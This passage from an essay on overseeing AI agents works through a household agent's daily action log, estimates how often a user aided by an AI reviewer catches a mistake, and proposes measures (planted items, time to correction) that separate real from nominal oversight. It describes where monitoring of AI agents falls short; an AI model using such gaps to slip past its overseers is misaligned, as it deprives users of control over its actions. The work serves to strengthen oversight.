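Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it presents automated review as safer than manual approval for most users. Most of its testers approved a dangerous command, but they met it in a long series of routine prompts. A developer checking a single important change knows that it matters and can take her time. The advice is sound as long as there are few such changes.

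### Five minutes for 300 actions

Suppose the traveller lets her agent run her household. On an ordinary day it works on 24 tasks and performs 300 actions. Of these, 230 are searches and look-ups, 66 are changes she can reverse and four are hard to reverse. She has five minutes in the evening to review the log.

The agent has already paid the electricity bill and answered the school, both within limits she set earlier. The other two hard-to-reverse actions are waiting for her. Her screen shows the following:

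| Part of the screen | What she sees | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for her decision | Pay £180 to a plumber the agent has never paid before | 1 min |
| Waiting for her decision | Cancel the home insurance and switch to a cheaper policy that doesn't cover water damage | 1 min |
| Done, but she can still undo it | 38 messages archived under one rule, two of which mention her address | 1 min |
| Assumptions and gaps | School trip entered for Thursday; the agent opened three of four messages about it | 1 min |
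| Random sample | The grocery order: her request, the result and the three steps that matter | 1 min |

The screen leaves out look-ups, failed attempts and routine changes, but the user can search for them in the full log. She also reads one randomly chosen task from the 20 that the reviewer didn't flag, which is 5% of them.

Whether this works depends mostly on the reviewer's false alarms. Suppose one of the 24 tasks contains a mistake and the reviewer performs as GLM-5.3 did on real coding sessions. It would flag about four tasks, which fits the screen. If she notices half of the mistakes in what she reads, her chance of catching this one is

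$$0.54 \times 0.5 + 0.46 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 28\%$$

The first part comes from the flagged tasks and the second from the random sample. With GPT-5.6 Luna's rates, the reviewer would miss far less but would flag about 20 tasks. The user would have time for only five of them, so her chance would fall to about 12%. If she ignored the reviewer and spent her five minutes on five random tasks, her chance would be 10%.

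These rates come from coding sessions, and household tasks may be easier or harder to judge. Fixed rules would probably do better than a model for some actions, since software can recognise every payment to a new payee. But a 28% chance of catching a one-off mistake is still low, so this evening check doesn't justify giving the agent enough access to empty her savings account.

The random sample adds little on a single day but is more useful over time. If the agent makes the same mistake in two unflagged tasks a day, she has a 72% chance of finding it within 25 days, provided she can recognise it.

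### How to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

A company could build such a screen and still not know whether it works. Four measures together would give a good idea:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | Share of sessions whose record the user opens, separately for flagged and unflagged sessions | She opens flagged records no more often than others |
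| Catch rate on planted items | Share of planted problems that she stops or reports, alongside the share of harmless items she rejects | She opens most records but catches few problems |
| Time to correction | Time from the agent's mistake until someone has corrected it | Most corrections come after the action has become irreversible |
| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in wrong results she accepted, compared with right results she accepted | She is equally sure of both |

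The share of log records that a user opens is the easiest measure to collect, but the least informative. A user can reach 100% by opening every record and closing it after two seconds. A low rate can be fine if the user opens the records that most need checking.

The catch rate is the measure closest to what matters, but one household produces too little data to estimate it precisely. If a user is shown one planted item a week and catches half of them, the rate measured over a year would still be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. A company can pool data from many users instead. It would need about 40 planted items per design, shown to different people, to tell a design with a 60% catch rate from one with a 30% catch rate.

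Time to correction should include mistakes that users discovered by other means, such as a phone call from the landlord. Otherwise a company could improve its average by counting only the mistakes that users found on its screen. The company should also report how many corrections came too late, because an average of three hours is fast enough for an archived message but too slow for a payment that becomes final after one hour.

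To measure how confident users are when they are wrong, the company has to ask them how sure they are about a small number of results and later find out which results were right. A log design that helps users catch slightly more errors but makes them certain about everything else could do more harm than good, because they would stop checking in other ways.

Mitchell and colleagues propose further signs of inattention that a company can look for in its usage data. A reviewer may be losing attention if her reviews get faster while her approval rate stays the same, if she spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, or if she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these is proof, because a practised reader also gets faster. They also lose their value once they become targets. If an employer requires at least 30 seconds per record, staff will leave each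 one open for 30 seconds whether or not they read it.
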